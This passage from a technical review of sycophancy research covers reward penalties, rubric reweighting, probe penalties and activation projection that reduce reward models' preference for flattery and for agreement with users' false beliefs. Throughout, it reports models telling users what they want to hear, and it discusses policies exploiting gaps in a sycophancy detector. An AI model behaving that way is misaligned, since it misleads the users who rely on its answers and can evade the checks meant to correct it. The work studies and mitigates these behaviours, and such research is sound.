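The researchers used the new reward to select the best candidate from the existing pool for each of 1,000 poems and mathematical solutions. They then trained the original model to reproduce the selected answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning, and added 250 ordinary instruction-following examples to help preserve its general abilities. They trained every policy on the same prompts and extra examples, and only the selected answers depended on the penalty.

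The researchers had each policy rate new texts twice, once after the user said they liked the text and once after the user said they disliked it. The difference between the two average ratings is the framing gap, which is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap for all three models, even on written arguments, which the fine-tuning did not include. At the stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing model they tested for comparison.

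So changing the reward did change the policy's behaviour. But the evidence covers only one form of sycophancy, in which a user states an opinion about a text and asks for a rating. It does not show whether the policies would also stick to a correct factual answer when a user challenged it. Gaebler and colleagues do not report whether the penalty made the feedback less receptive, although the grading instructions were designed to leave tone alone.

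Some of the framing gap remained even at the strongest penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. If the grader mistakenly gives a sycophantic answer a low sycophancy score, the reward may still select that answer. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies the mistaken score. The researchers suggest averaging several gradings of each answer.

The comparison with a fresh reply probably adds noise too. If the model rates a poem 3 on one attempt and 4 on another, the same answer can get a different sycophancy score each time. The grading instructions tell the grader to ignore this possibility, because random differences should even out over many comparisons. That is reasonable for fitting weights to hundreds of rankings, but the choice of a training example depends on the scores of a handful of answers, which are too few for the differences to even out.

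### Sign constraints

Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy was easy to spot because Gaebler and colleagues were studying sycophancy. A developer looking through 89 weights might miss a similar mistake elsewhere. The researchers therefore fitted a second version of each reward with sign constraints, which kept weights at zero or above for desirable behaviour and at zero or below for undesirable behaviour. They left the two items on political argument unconstrained, since neither sign is right or wrong.

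The rankings still determine how much each item matters, but they can no longer give a fault a positive weight. In the invented example, the fit would give sycophancy a weight of zero instead of 0.3 and choose new weights for helpfulness and accuracy. If sycophantic answers also tend to score well on helpfulness, the weight on helpfulness might rise and restore part of their bonus. A sign constraint also only rules out a positive weight for sycophancy, so a developer who wants a penalty may still have to set one by hand. The experiments gave similar results with and without the constraints.

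Sign constraints require knowing whether higher scores on each feature are better or worse. In the Flan-T5-XL version of Go and colleagues' reward, the largest weight was +0.42, on a feature called "fail-to-consider-context". Judging by the name, this weight seems to reward a fault, but higher scores on the feature could equally be better.

### Biases that the rubric cannot express

A developer can correct a weight only if the rubric contains an item for the unwanted behaviour. Rubrics can also protect against some biases by having no item that expresses them. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with gender stereotypes.

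In their task, the model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two jobs. Women hold at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers presented each description once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The rubric's discrimination item compares the model's answer with a new answer to the same description with signs of gender removed. Because the item measures how much the two answers differ, but not which gender benefits, its weight can reward or penalise unequal treatment but can't directly favour recommending nursing to women and construction to men.

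The researchers started with each model's own preferences between the two recommendations. They then gave each preference that went against the stereotype a probability q of being reversed, and raised q in steps from 0 to 1. At q = 1, every label favoured the stereotypical job. They used these labels to fit rubric-based rewards and to fine-tune five conventional reward models, then used each reward to select training answers for a policy.

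The share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with q for policies trained with conventional reward models, but changed little for those trained with rubric-based rewards, with or without sign constraints. The same pattern appeared when the policies recommended films to men and women, a task they were not trained on.

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric-based rewards to 200 hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the other tests, but fine-tuned the conventional reward models only on 400 hiring pairs. The unaltered rankings may have diluted the bias in the rubric-based rewards. Training the conventional models on the same mixture would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric itself.

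Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain the mechanism more fully in an earlier study of university admissions, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's.

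One set of models predicted the labels from ordinary embeddings of the application documents. The researchers measured each model's bias by changing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and comparing the predicted scores. They show that, for an ideal predictor,

bias = bias with true labels + 2b · G,

where G is how much the apparent switch from woman to man raises the probability that the representation assigns to the applicant being male. For the ordinary embeddings, G was 0.912. At b = 2.5, the biased labels therefore add about 4.6 points to a man's predicted score relative to an otherwise identical woman's. When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, almost no women remained.

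After names and pronouns were removed from the documents, a classifier could still distinguish men from women, ranking a random pair correctly 81% of the time.

The alternative replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. These measures barely change when the signs of gender change, so G is close to zero and the models showed virtually no bias at any value of b. These models predicted the biased labels less accurately than models using the ordinary embeddings, but predicted the original scores more accurately. Crome's slightly lower accuracy on UltraFeedback's own labels may be a similar case. If labels contain a known bias, accuracy on held-out labels is a poor way to choose between reward models.

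The admissions test was favourable because staff from the same programme had helped design the measures and had produced the scores used as ground truth. Isley and colleagues point out that biased labels can distort the weights even on legitimate items. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women may give public service too little weight.

The same problem makes leaving sycophancy out of a rubric less effective, because items for warmth or helpfulness could capture part of the preference for it. A sycophancy item with a negative weight seems better than no item.

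### Side effects on other behaviour

Changing one weight may affect behaviours other than the intended one. Gaebler and colleagues tested for this by changing the rewards for political argument and for helpfulness. Rewarding conservative argument and penalising liberal argument moved all three models towards conservative answers, including on topics absent from training. The resulting policies covered a range of political positions comparable to that of existing models.

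Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made answers more helpful and also more harmful. This is unsurprising because the researchers chose requests for which the more helpful answer was less safe. A developer can use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but not to remove the trade-off.

Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some policies more liberal, especially versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed strongly towards conservative answers. They consider some interaction inevitable because judgments about harm are partly political.

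The policies largely kept their general abilities. Scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, stayed broadly stable. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Gemma's policies mostly scored higher than the original model, while those of Qwen and GPT-OSS mostly scored lower. Scores did not fall consistently as the sycophancy penalty grew, so the fine-tuning itself seems more likely to have caused these differences than the change in weights. Each test used only 200 questions, and the researchers trained one policy per setting, so they could have missed small side effects.

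Behaviours that no rubric item covers are harder to check. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that training may push a policy towards something the rubric omits, and their measurements might not reveal it. Even a rubric of 329 items leaves gaps, and the experiments used only 89. Most of those 89 items also kept their fitted weights throughout, so it is unknown whether, for example, a higher weight on expressing uncertainty would reduce hallucination.

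### Fixed candidates and reinforcement learning

All of these policies learned from candidates that existed before the researchers changed any weights. This makes the experiments easy to interpret, because two policies differ only in which candidates the rewards selected. It also limits how strongly the training can exploit a flaw in the reward, because with five candidates per poem, a grading error can at most select one of the other four.

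In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training and could find kinds of answers that the grader consistently misjudges, as has happened with other rubric-based rewards. A sycophancy penalty might teach the policy to defer in ways the grader misses, for instance by keeping its rating the same but dropping its most serious criticism. The grading instructions cover dropped criticisms, but a grader is more likely to overlook one than a changed rating.

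Mu and colleagues' results with PPO are somewhat reassuring, but their reward used far fewer features and included a conventional reward model. Applying their procedure to Gaebler and colleagues' rubric would also take a lot of computation. If the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a grader that scored 89 items separately would make 712 judgments per prompt. The counterfactual items would also require new replies.

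## Subtracting a penalty for agreement with false beliefs

Gaebler and colleagues set the size of their sycophancy penalty by trying several values and comparing the trained policies. Shapira and colleagues instead calculate how large a penalty must be to keep training from making a policy more sycophantic. Their correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the formula for λ from their account of why training increases sycophancy. The correction works with any reward, including a conventional reward model that has no rubric items to reweight.

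### Why training raises agreement

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. Before training, 40% of the policy's answers agree and the rest correct the mistake. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correcting answer 0.5. (The question comes from the paper, but the numbers are invented.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
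|---|---|---|
| x | A prompt in which the user expresses a false belief | The question about muscle |
| y | An answer to x | |
| π_base(y) | The probability of y under the base policy, before training | |
| r(y) | The reward for y | 1.0 or 0.5 |
| A(y) | 1 if y agrees with the user's belief, 0 if it corrects it | |
| p | The share of the base policy's answers that agree | 0.4 |
| β | The strength of optimisation | 2 |

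The β in this table is the inverse of the KL weight in the opening section, so a larger β lets the policy move further from the base policy. In these symbols, the idealised solution given there is

π_trained(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers. The share of agreeing answers after training is therefore E[A · e^(βr)] / Z, where E now averages over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the original share, E[A], gives

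change in agreement = (E[A · e^(βr)] − E[A] · E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training raises agreement exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. The same identity holds for any other property of an answer, such as its length.

Since A is always 0 or 1, the result can be written more simply. Let m_1 be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m_0 the average over the correcting ones. Then

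agreement after training = p · m_1 / (p · m_1 + (1 − p) · m_0).

In the example, m_1 is e^2, or 7.39, and m_0 is e^1, or 2.72. Agreement rises from 40% to 2.96 / (2.96 + 1.63), which is about 64%.

The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small when the base policy nearly always gives the same answer. If 1% of the base policy's answers agreed, the same rewards would raise agreement to 2.7%. Training raises agreement most on questions where the base policy's answers are split between agreeing and disagreeing.

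### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · Δ,

where Δ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the example Δ is 0.5, so at a β of 0.1 agreement rises by about 1.2 percentage points. Under weak optimisation, then, a developer only has to compare two averages to know which way the policy will move.

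Under strong optimisation, agreement can rise even when correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few answers with very high rewards cause this. In one version of it, every correcting answer gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, perhaps an especially polished piece of flattery, gets 5. Correcting answers average 0.5 more, and at a β of 0.1 agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39%. At a β of 1 it rises to 79%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare answer with a reward of 5.

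Best-of-N follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. An answer is selected if the other N − 1 all score no higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1). The change in agreement is then N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)). As N grows, only the top of the reward distribution matters. The best-of-N formula is exact, whereas real reinforcement learning only approximates the exponential formula.

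### How labels create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, provide no information about how the two groups compare.

For a given mixed pair, let P be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the labels perfectly gives the pair a reward gap equal to the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Averaging over all mixed pairs gives

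Δ = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

If labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, Δ is 0.41, the same bonus as in the opening section.

Δ can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds have no lower limit and a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives them a lower average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing answers win nearly every comparison.

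That exception offers little protection in practice. With these rewards and a β of 2, agreement would still rise from 40% to 57%, because the model would stop giving the crude answers and keep giving the ones that labellers mildly prefer.

Real preferences never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove that

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

B is the labellers' average log-odds on mixed pairs, and ε is the average difference between the labellers' probabilities and the reward model's. All these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the reward model is off by 1.8 percentage points on average, a B of 0.41 guarantees a gap of at least 0.2. If the reward model fits much worse than that, the bound no longer guarantees any gap.

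If labellers favour agreement because they share the user's misconception, the bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labelling does. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they favour agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims by a large margin, which fits the conjecture. However, preference datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

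### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues impose one condition on the trained policy, which is that on a prompt with a false belief it must not agree more often than the base policy did. Many policies meet this condition, including the base policy itself. To keep as much as possible of what training teaches, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary training will produce it if the reward on false-belief prompts becomes

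r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y).

The reward doesn't change on prompts without a false belief. On a prompt with one, every answer that agrees with the belief gets the same penalty, so training shifts probability from agreement to correction without changing how the reward ranks answers within either group. For example, training still makes a clear correction more likely relative to a muddled one, as it would under the original reward.

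To find λ, note that the penalty multiplies m_1 by e^(−βλ). Agreement after training equals p, its original share, when

e^(−βλ) · m_1 = m_0.

Taking logarithms gives λ = (1/β) · ln(m_1 / m_0). If m_1 is no larger than m_0, training does not raise agreement and no penalty is needed. The full formula is therefore

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m_1 / m_0)).

In the muscle example, ln(7.39 / 2.72) is 1, and the penalty is half of that, 0.5. Agreeing answers now earn 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as corrections, so training leaves agreement at 40%.

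The right λ usually depends on β. In the case where one agreeing answer in ten earns 5, λ is zero at a β of 0.1, 1.76 at a β of 1 and 2.85 at a β of 2. A developer who decides to optimise harder has to recalculate λ. The estimate may also be poor, because at a high β rare answers dominate m_1, and a sample of 64 answers will probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand.

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all false-belief prompts. It guarantees only that average agreement doesn't rise, so the policy may still become more sycophantic on some prompts.

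### How common the reward gap is

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a set of tests by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three open reward models scored the answers. They had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

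The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an answer. On most prompts, then, the correcting answers had the higher average reward, so training should make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

Some of the positive gaps may have little to do with agreement. The instruction to support the user also barred the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, which probably made the agreeing answers sound more confident. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer wrong answers without a hedge, so part of the gap could be a reward for confidence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts are included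 in the total, some of the gaps are harmless.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. This shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification can predict what happens with a policy's ordinary answers. The match is not surprising, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers.

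The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A public model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. But Shapira and colleagues did not train it against the reward models they measured, so the comparison doesn't link the increase to a particular gap.

None of these experiments used the correction. Shapira and colleagues proved that, for an idealised policy and a perfect detector of agreement, the correction is the smallest change that prevents an increase in agreement. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward, and they left open whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

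### Earlier and later experiments with a penalty

A cruder penalty already existed. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations as it read an answer. They used about 400 labelled examples. Agreement with a user's correct statement counted as not sycophantic, because a probe trained only on matters of opinion had learned to penalise all agreement. The new reward was

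R − λ · S,

where R is the original reward and S is the probe's score, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. They set λ so that, across 32 answers to the same request, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

In the test, a language model commented on each of 300 poems three times, once for a user who liked the poem, once for a user who disliked it, and once for a user who gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Using the no-opinion comments as a baseline, Papadatos and Freedman measured how often users who liked a poem got more positive feedback, minus how often users who disliked it did. When they selected comments by best-of-N with UltraRM, an open reward model, this difference grew as N rose to 32, but with the penalty it shrank.

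With a second reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as N grew even under the original reward, and it fell faster with the penalty. This fits the finding that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the particular reward. Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated preferences, which may be why it didn't favour flattery, though Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it may have been too small to learn to favour it.

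Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as support for a single global penalty, but it supports the general approach more than their formula. The probe's score applies to every prompt, and a negative score raises the reward, so nothing makes the penalty's effect stop at the base policy's level. Some of the probe's training examples paired flattering comments on poems with neutral ones, so the penalty may have favoured bland feedback. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments stayed useful.

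Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used GRPO to train policies on a reward with five terms, one of which penalises hedging and agreement with the opinion the user asserts. When they removed that term, a score that combines hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, while their other measures hardly changed. The same language model detected agreement for both the reward and this score, so a test with different prompts, SycophancyEval, is more informative. On that test, five models trained with the full reward went along with a wrong answer suggested by the user 16 to 17 percentage points less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%.

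These policies improved, but the other four terms also contributed, and Mohsin and colleagues chose the weights by experiment. Their training did not help with moral sycophancy or with uncritical acceptance of the user's framing.

### A detector that survives optimisation

The proof assumes that A is always right. A real detector will miss some agreeing answers, and those keep their full reward. Suppose that in the example about muscle it misses one agreeing answer in ten. With λ at 0.5 and β at 2, agreement ends at 44% instead of 40%, which is tolerable. With β at 6, it ends at 66%, and most of the remaining agreement is in answers that the detector misses. At that β, even an infinite penalty would leave agreement at 57%. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit a detector's systematic errors.

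Experiments on related penalties suggest that detectors lose accuracy during training but that developers can often restore it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained language models against probes for toxic content. New probes fitted after training were highly accurate, so the models still represented toxicity in a form that probes could detect. These probes used the activations of the model being trained, which can shift during training. The probe in Papadatos and Freedman's experiment uses the activations of a separate reward model. If the developer keeps that model fixed, a policy can avoid the penalty only by changing its answers.

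A penalty on individual answers also fails if no individual answer shows the fault. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a case in which DPO made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon its answer when challenged. A language model classified less than 1% of the training data as sycophantic. The suspected cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo 3 may have learned to resemble it in this way too, even from answers on unrelated subjects.

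Adjusting the reward of each answer reduced sycophancy, but it also weakened the learning DPO was meant to produce, much as a lower learning rate would. It worked better to penalize the model for relying on an internal direction associated with sycophancy when it separated preferred from rejected answers. Fel and colleagues found that this kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the gains on benchmarks. During training, the original detector's chance of ranking a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, but a refitted detector recovered the lost accuracy.

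DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own. If the policy begins to flatter users during reinforcement learning, the flattery will appear in its answers, and a penalty can lower the reward for those answers.

### Knowing which beliefs are false

The penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, so the developer has to identify those prompts. If the user in the example had been right and the rewards had been the same, a λ of 0.5 would have blocked an improvement by holding agreement at 40% when ordinary training would have raised it to 64%.

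This kind of overcorrection does occur. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a user tentatively suggested the correct answers to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The paper found that training models simply to be sceptical of users can lead them to reject true information. Its own method, which rewards better reasoning, did better, and a version of Qwen trained with it accepted 79.6% of the valid corrections.

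*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. On half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly, and the user or the source then gave the right answer. Methods that made models defer less to users also made them learn less from the reliable source, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87. A developer who measures only sycophancy would count both declines as progress.

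For quiz questions, the developer can insert a suggestion they know is wrong. In ordinary conversations, someone has to judge whether the user's claim is false, and people disagree about many moral and personal matters. A language model could judge the claims, but it will miss the misconceptions that it shares. The policy may well be undecided on those same questions, and training raises agreement most where the policy is undecided.

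Some methods avoid truth labels. Mohsin and colleagues use the answer the model gives without pressure as the standard, as in Gaebler and colleagues' counterfactual comparison. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward calculated from a group of the policy's own responses. Neither reward indicates when the policy's own position is mistaken.

### Sycophancy that is already there

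Even with a perfect detector and perfect knowledge of the facts, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. In the example, 40% of answers after training still endorse the myth about muscle. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and a penalty of this size would have left that sycophancy in place.

A developer can aim lower with the same derivation. To bring agreement down to a target share t, the penalty has to be

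λ = (1/β) · [ln(m_1 / m_0) + ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))].

In the example, a target of 10% requires a λ of about 1.40 instead of 0.5. This larger penalty goes beyond the minimal correction, so the policy is further from the one ordinary training would produce. It also relies more heavily on the detector. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, the larger penalty reduces agreement only to 22%.

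## Removing a bias from a reward model's internal representation

A developer can remove a bias's direction from the reward model's activations instead of penalising the bias from outside. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining, using about 500 contrasting examples for most tests. They tried it on the five reward models that, as the opening section described, give hedged answers lower scores. Three are from the Skywork family, one is from the research institute AllenAI, and one is an older model based on DeBERTa. The method worked well for hedging and mostly well for length, but it failed for agreement with the user.

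### From contrasting examples to a direction

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's last internal state, a long list of numbers here called the activation. They do this before the final linear layer computes the reward by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

The bias direction p for hedging is the difference between two average activations, scaled to a length of 1. One average is over answers that begin with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other is over the same answers to the same questions without those words. Because the answers are otherwise identical, their content largely cancels and the difference reflects the hedge.

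The quantity p · h, which multiplies matching numbers and adds them up, measures how far an activation h points along p. The correction, called null-space projection, subtracts that part:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p.

The strength α is normally 1, which removes the component completely.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and direct answers average (3, 4) while hedged ones average (1, 4). The difference is (2, 0), which scales to the unit vector p = (1, 0). If the scoring weights are (0.5, 1), a direct answer with activation (3, 4) gets a reward of 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. Projecting out p changes its activation to (0, 4), and the reward falls to 4. The hedged version's reward falls from 4.5 to 4, so hedging no longer lowers the reward.

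| Strength α | Reward, direct answer | Reward, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Above a strength of 1, the correction overshoots and starts to favour the hedged answer.

If the last layer is linear, projection at full strength has the same effect as changing the scoring weights from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1). This resembles setting a rubric item's weight to zero, except that the item is a direction in the activations. It also resembles Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, but with projection, the reward model's own weight on the direction determines the size of the correction. The developer doesn't have to know whether the model rewards or penalises the attribute, because projection removes either effect.

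Removing the length direction reduced the AllenAI model's bias against long answers. On school mathematics problems, the model had scored a correct answer above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long-winded. Projection raised the second figure to 75.5% and left the first almost unchanged. The DeBERTa model had the opposite bias. It scored correct answers above wrong ones 83.7% of the time when the correct answers were long and 49.5% when they were concise, no better than guessing. After projection both figures were about 46%, so its earlier accuracy on long answers had come from a bias toward length.

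### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested the hedging direction on four sets of questions about knowledge and reasoning. When they added the hedge to correct answers only, the reward models' accuracy at scoring correct answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After they removed the direction by projection, the loss was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, so the hedge hardly affected accuracy.

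However, a good reward model should prefer a direct answer when the answer is right and a hedged one when it is wrong. The table gives results for Skywork-Qwen-8B on MMLU as percentages of comparisons.

| Preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer over direct wrong answer | 6.1 | 69.7 |
| Hedged correct answer over direct wrong answer | 55.6 | 79.9 |
| Direct correct answer over hedged correct answer, where the model can identify the correct answer | 99.8 | 69.6 |
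| Direct correct answer over hedged correct answer, where it cannot | 98.7 | 49.7 |

Before projection, the model preferred direct answers whether or not it could identify them as correct. Afterwards, it preferred them much more often when it could identify them as correct than when it couldn't. The general bias against hedging had apparently masked a more sensible preference encoded elsewhere in the activation. But this preference is weak, since the corrected reward models favoured hedging on a wrong answer between 44% and 83% of the time across all models and question sets.

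Because every training pair used the same phrase, the direction might represent that phrase rather than uncertainty in general. Fein and colleagues checked this on RewardBench 2, whose answers do not follow the template. For 257 pairs in which projection changed the preferred answer, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of each answer from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The direction seems to represent other expressions of doubt too, though the difference is modest.

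### Stated confidence

In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer without a label. A positive correlation means the model tends to reward high confidence on questions it can judge. They built a direction for each confidence level and removed all three at several strengths.

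| Reward model | No change | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Those two started with the highest correlations, so their response to confidence labels probably contained useful information as well as bias. At a strength of 1.5, the correlation fell to nearly zero for every model that had one. This may be because, as in the two-number example, too strong a correction replaces one blanket preference with its opposite.

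A developer would therefore need labelled questions to choose the strength for each reward model. Even the best correlation, 0.386, is fairly weak, and rewarding calibrated confidence directly may work better.

### Effects on other judgments

Projection could also remove information that the reward model needs elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy over the five models was 70.1% both before any change and after removing the hedging direction. It fell to 69.3% after removing the direction for length or position (a preference for answer options in certain places), or after removing several directions together.

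Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more. That margin is lenient, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured losses were smaller. Among the four stronger models, the largest loss from removing a single direction was 1.9 points, when the length direction was removed from AllenAI's model.

### Why agreement resisted removal

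To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward model gave that answer the highest score. On questions that a model got right without a suggestion, the five models gave a suggested wrong answer the highest score between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

They then built a direction from answers that did and did not match the user's suggestion, and removed that direction. The table shows how often each model agreed before and after the removal, as a simple average over the four question sets. Harmful agreement means accepting a wrong suggestion on a question the model could otherwise judge. Helpful agreement means accepting a correct suggestion on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

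| Reward model | Harmful agreement (%) | Helpful agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 → 64 | 44 → 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 → 35 | 47 → 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 → 18 | 44 → 26 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 → 50 | 82 → 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 → 24 | 39 → 27 |

Helpful agreement fell much more than harmful agreement. On the mathematics questions, removing the direction even raised AllenAI's harmful agreement from 76% to 89%.

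Helpful agreement is lost because the contrasting pairs used to build the direction differ in whether the answer matches the user, not in whether the user is right. Suppose that a reward model adds 1 point to any answer that matches the user's suggestion. On one question, it would otherwise score the correct answer 0.5 points higher, but the user suggests a wrong answer, which then wins by 0.5. On another, it would otherwise score a wrong answer 0.5 points higher, but the user suggests the correct one, which then wins by 0.5. Removing the bonus corrects the first error but introduces an error on the second question. Because the same bonus produces both effects, no choice of strength can correct the first error without introducing the second.

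A user's statement is evidence, particularly on questions that the model gets wrong by itself. Having a reward model judge answers independently, and losing helpful agreement as a result, is defensible if the model knows more than its users. But a developer who uses this method gains little in return for that loss, because most of the harmful agreement remains. In the invented example, removing the bonus would eliminate harmful agreement completely. Harmful agreement persisted in the experiment, which suggests that the preference for agreement is spread over more than one direction.

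A separate test supports this explanation. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a correct one. Given a random example of each, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly between 49% and 77% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers for hedged and direct answers ranked between 81% and 100% of pairs correctly, and removing a single direction from the activations reduced this to between 52% and 56%. The reward models therefore have no direction for agreeing with a falsehood that is as clear as the one for hedging.

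Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into low-complexity biases, such as length, hedging and position, and high-complexity biases, which include sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For example, all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

How a developer should correct for an attribute depends on whether it should affect the reward in the same way in every context. Length should usually earn nothing in itself, so subtracting its effect is reasonable. Agreement should be rewarded when the user is right and penalized when the user is wrong. Correcting for it therefore requires labels of true and false claims, as the agreement penalty does, or training pairs in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

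### Correcting many features at once

A single direction may also be too crude because it mixes several features. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich instead correct reward models with sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues also used to find features in preference data. Here the autoencoder rewrites the reward model's activations at an intermediate layer as a much longer list of features.

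The researchers study cases where a reward model ranks two answers correctly, then reverses the ranking after a change that should not matter. They produce these reversals in three ways.

- GPT-4o paraphrases the words to which the reward is most sensitive, repeating the process until the preference flips.
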